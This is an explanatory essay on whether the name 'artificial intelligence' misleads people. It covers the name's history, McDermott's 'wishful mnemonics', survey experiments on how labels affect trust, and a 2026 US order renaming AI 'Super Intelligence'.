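Some critics think people would make fewer of these mistakes if the field had a duller name. They say "artificial intelligence" leads listeners to expect a mind, and so to trust the technology too much or fear it for the wrong reasons. Researchers have tested this by changing the term and asking people what they believe.

### How the field got its name

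McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for the Dartmouth proposal. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, already covered some of the same subjects. Its leading figure was the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In a blog post, *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*, Willison (2024) quotes McCarthy's 1988 recollection that he wanted "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". McCarthy thought cybernetics was misguided in concentrating on analog feedback, and he didn't want to accept Wiener as a guru or have to argue with him.

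Newell and Simon preferred "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence", and used it in the title of their 1956 paper on a program that proved theorems in logic. Few people would mistake that phrase for a claim about minds, but it is broad enough to include processing a large company's payroll.

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objects that the name "artificial intelligence" came from a search for funding and a distinctive brand, not from scientific classification. McCarthy's recollection supports the claim about branding. But a name's origin doesn't determine how listeners understand it. For example, "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", but people still understand that atoms can be split.

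### Wishful mnemonics

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about how they named parts of their programs. Programmers often name a routine after its purpose. The name SORT does no harm, because everyone knows what sorting is and can check whether the list comes out in order. A researcher who names his main loop UNDERSTAND has no such check, and he has assumed what he set out to show. McDermott called names like this "wishful mnemonics". He says such a researcher may mislead many people, "most prominently himself", in passages reproduced on TurnTrout, the website of the AI researcher Alex Turner.

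McDermott's remedy was to rename the UNDERSTAND loop G0034 and see whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding. Suppose a program receives the words "doctor" and "scalpel" and follows links from each through a network of concepts until the paths meet at "surgery". The name UNDERSTAND makes this output look like insight, but with the name G0034 we see only that the routine found a word connected to two others, and we ask what else understanding would take. McDermott also allowed names that describe what a routine does, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. He admitted that Conniver, a programming language he had helped design, also used wishful names. It called its multiple databases "contexts", which made understanding a sentence in context sound easy.

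Turner thinks AI safety researchers still make this mistake. "Reward", for example, sounds like something a system wants. A trained system might try to get more reward, but somebody who called the training signal G0034 would have to argue for that instead of inferring it from the name. Turner accepts that researchers need some of these terms to communicate, but suggests they at least replace them in their own thinking.

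In 2021, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell extended McDermott's warning to benchmarks. A program that beats the human score on the General Language Understanding Evaluation has only done better on that set of questions, but the test's name makes it seem to understand language better than people do. McDermott's remedy would work here too, since a program that beat people on a test called G0035 would not make headlines.

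### Changing the label

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of the name itself. They showed each of 397 people, most of them British, one of ten terms without describing any system. The participants then rated their agreement with statements about it from 1 to 5.

People gave "artificial intelligence" the highest average rating for human-like traits such as intentions and free will, at 2.39, compared with 1.97 for "algorithm" and 1.76 for "computer program". That is still below the midpoint of 3, so people mostly disagreed that AI had such traits. They rated its competence at 4.01, slightly below "computer program" at 4.10 and "computer" at 4.23, but well above "sophisticated statistical model" at 3.44.

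The same people also judged whether the thing they had been reading about would do 13 tasks better or worse than a human. Ratings for the other labels did not differ significantly from those for "artificial intelligence", and the largest gap was 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Ratings varied between tasks by up to 1.8 points. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with humans led people to treat every label as meaning only "not a human".

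In a second experiment, 622 people read a short story about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system assigned him to check part of a factory's machinery. In another, it evaluated his phone calls with customers. The researchers changed only the name of whoever or whatever made the decision, then asked how much people trusted it to do the job well, from 1 to 7:

| Decision-maker | Trust in assigning work | Trust in evaluating calls |
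| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager | 5.38 | 4.61 |
| Computer program | 5.28 | 2.66 |
| Robot | 5.14 | 3.04 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.94 | 2.48 |
| Automated system | 4.86 | 2.77 |
| Algorithm | 4.73 | 3.06 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.60 | 3.67 |

For evaluating calls, people trusted "artificial intelligence" least, 1.19 points below "sophisticated statistical model". That is about one standard deviation, a large gap for a change of a few words. For assigning work, they trusted the statistical model least. Each group had only 40 to 48 people, so the order of close scores means little, and the labels made no significant difference to answers to a longer set of questions about whether the procedure was just. Still, in evaluating calls, the more sensitive task, the name "artificial intelligence" was associated with too little trust, if anything, rather than the excessive trust its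 critics fear.

The stories came from an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee, who had found no significant difference in how much people trusted a manager or an algorithm to assign work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but with the other four labels people trusted the system significantly less than the manager. A researcher could therefore reach a different conclusion about people's trust in machines by choosing a different word for the machine.

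### Changing the description

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) varied whole product descriptions. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal programs and two drones, and described each product in both human-like and neutral language. In the neutral versions, for example, they replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching". For every pair, each of 954 people saw one product described in human-like language and the other in neutral language, then chose which to trust.

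Asked which product they would trust for their own use, people picked the human-like description 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51%. That isn't significantly different from half, and with so many choices a strong general preference would almost certainly have shown up. People did favour human-like descriptions of recommendation programs and personal assistants, and in the first of two rounds they favoured neutral descriptions of drones. But the researchers made dozens of such comparisons, so a few could have come out significant by chance.

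The forced choice limits what we can conclude. Some participants distrusted both products and picked whichever could do less damage, so their choices may have depended more on the product than on the wording. Some product names, such as "AI Scan Guards", also kept the letters "AI" in both versions.

*The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025) compares two adjectives for AI in cars. We usually call people "trustworthy", while "reliable" also describes machines. People who read short stories about drivers' mishaps judged blame in much the same way under either label, and they were no more confident about using the technology with one label than with the other.

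In a larger experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured Americans' opinions before and after they read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. One version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers had 815 responses after removing people who failed a reading test.

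They compared how the two versions affected 13 measures of opinion, including whether AI would replace doctors and whether people might lose control of it. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other, how good AI would be at teaching. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven measures and weakly favoured an effect on the teaching measure.

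To check that reading could change opinions at all, Hou and colleagues gave 97 of the participants articles warning of catastrophe. Those participants became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, which suggests that a text's claims matter more than whether it uses human-like verbs. But the articles didn't clearly change opinions about losing control of AI, so we learn less from the failure of a few human-like verbs to change those opinions.

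Both versions also used the name "AI". The experiment is good evidence about words such as "think" and "decide", but not about the effect of removing the name.

### Different beliefs and mistaken beliefs

A name misleads people only if it makes their beliefs less accurate. None of these experiments compared participants' beliefs with how well a real system performed. The participants who did not trust "artificial intelligence" to judge Chris's calls may have been wise, since nobody told them how well the system worked.

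Langer and colleagues suggest giving a real program different names and watching whether people follow its advice. Suppose researchers know that a program gets 80 cases out of 100 right, and they call it "AI" for half the participants and "a statistical model" for the other half. If the people who hear "AI" accept more of the 20 wrong answers but no more of the 80 right ones, the name has misled them.

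The critics can fairly reply that people have heard about AI for years, and that changing the wording for half an hour can't undo that. Hou and colleagues agree that repeated exposure might have a larger effect. That is a reason to run longer studies, not evidence that the effect exists. So far the experiments support the claim that "artificial intelligence" sounds more human-like than most alternatives, but they give little support to the stronger claim that the name makes people overestimate what the technology can do.

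### One name for many technologies

Another complaint is that the name covers too much. Inie and colleagues, who include the linguist Emily Bender, think "AI" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies. A chess program, a language model and a bank's loan-scoring formula work and fail in different ways, but a headline writer can call them all AI. A town council that reads about AI spotting tumours might then be readier to buy "AI" marketed as able to predict which tenants will stop paying rent, even though the tumour program's accuracy is no evidence that the rent program works.

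People can make the same mistake with failures. One participant in Inie and colleagues' study objected to AI in the justice system because it was "prone to making up information". Language models do that, but a program that only calculates a risk score can't invent a court case, even if it has other faults.

Many useful words cover unlike things. Sinha compares "AI" to what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance, in which members share overlapping features but no single essential one. "Medicine", for example, covers both aspirin and chemotherapy. Few patients treat the success of one as evidence for the other, because each drug has its own name and regulators test each separately. The council could likewise keep the word "AI" if it also asked what kind of program it was buying and how well that program had predicted past tenants' payments.

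Langer and colleagues' results suggest that people distinguish between uses of AI. On a scale where 3 means as good as a human, participants rated systems at about 3.8 for predicting the weather and 1.9 for diagnosing mental illness. But people may judge these differences poorly. One of Inie and colleagues' participants expected a skin-diagnosis program to make fewer errors because it compared photographs, which is not a safe assumption.

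Some inferences from one use to another are also reasonable. Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a model's success at translation is some evidence that it will summarize reports well. The umbrella term causes trouble when it hides the difference between that inference and the council's.

### Proposals to replace it

In 2022 Emily Tucker, who directs the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, wrote that the center would stop using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". According to Inie and colleagues, the center wanted to expose and reduce the harm that digital technologies do, and worried that the public would assume the technologies were more capable than they are. Inie and colleagues propose "probabilistic automation" instead, though they find discussion clearest when people name the specific task. "Probabilistic automation"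 passes McDermott's test because it describes what the systems do, but it doesn't suit every kind of AI, since a chess program can search through positions without using probabilities.

Critics also want writers to say who is responsible. In Hou and colleagues' neutral text, companies use recommendation systems to influence what people buy, while in the human-like text the systems themselves influence people. The neutral wording is better because it identifies somebody who could change the system, but it didn't noticeably alter how readers divided the blame for harm among the user, the developer and the AI.

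Accurate wording can also mislead. When Inie and colleagues described an email assistant as "powered by automatic pattern matching", one participant, not realizing it was AI, trusted it with data "more than any AI". Another preferred a legal program because they thought it didn't use neural networks, which the researchers had called "weighted networks".

Willison had tried to avoid the term "AI" himself because he worried it made readers imagine robots from science fiction. He gave up because he had to explain "large language models" at the start of every article. He agrees that people cause harm when they let untrustworthy systems make important decisions, but he doesn't think refusing to say "AI" helps them understand what the systems can do. Telling someone "it's not actually intelligent" also starts an argument about what intelligence is, which delays discussion of the system's faults.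 Two days after publishing the post, Willison called it clumsy and wrote a follow-up.

His practical point still holds. Looking up every citation will keep a lawyer from filing invented cases whatever she calls the program, but learning to say "probabilistic automation" may not stop her. His own suggestion, telling people that ChatGPT is "not AGI", is harder to defend now. He thought nobody could dispute it, but two years later four academics argued in *Nature* that machines had achieved general intelligence.

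Companies profit from the name, which is a stronger reason to object to it. Willison quotes the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz, who says that marketers and executives use "AI" *because* investors and customers confuse it with something grander. Langer and colleagues mention a 2019 report that about 40% of Europe's "AI startups" didn't use AI. Asking to see the program would protect an investor better than insisting on a different name for it.

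### "Super intelligence"

President Trump wants to change the name for nearly the opposite reason. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported his plan on 22 September, the day he spoke at the United Nations. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes his complaint that the word "artificial" "makes intelligence fake". "Artificial" can mean fake, as in artificial flowers, but it can also mean made by people, as in artificial light, which is real light. Trump's complaint depends on the first meaning, and McCarthy's name makes sense with the second.

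A week later Trump signed an executive order (reproduced in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents wherever the law allows. They don't have to change old regulations or contracts, and the order doesn't cover the wording of statutes, so officials will have to remember that a law on artificial intelligence and a new report on Super Intelligence may concern the same program. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

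The order's stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what people envisioned when the field got its name. This is doubtful, because the Dartmouth proposal already aimed for machines that would use language, form abstractions and improve themselves.

In Hindustan Times' *‘Far bigger than internet’*, Trump says that President Xi Jinping of China "loves" the new name. But the Chinese government hasn't adopted it for the two countries' planned talks. The American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

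The main objection is that "super intelligence" already has a meaning. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that scientists use it for AI that outperforms people at every conceivable task, which today's systems don't do. Simon Coghlan, a digital ethics lecturer at the University of Melbourne, thinks the new usage exaggerates what AI can do and doubts that it will last. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls it "just marketing" that suits the companies.

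The old meaning also matters in law. Senator Bernie Sanders has backed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, with penalties like those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. If officials also call a program that sorts the mail "superintelligence", readers of such a bill will have to check which meaning it uses. The new name also covers as many different technologies as the old one.

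Hindustan Times describes the renaming as an attempt to improve public opinion, and cites a poll in which 73% of people said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that a change of wording won't reduce that opposition much. It also won't lower the electricity bills that people may blame on data centres.

A grand name can also hurt the people who use it. McDermott joked that if researchers had called "mechanical translation" "word-by-word text manipulation", they might still have been getting government money. In September the Trump administration launched America.gov, a website that answers questions about government services. Someone who gets a wrong answer about her taxes there will probably be more annoyed if the government has told her it came from Super Intelligence.
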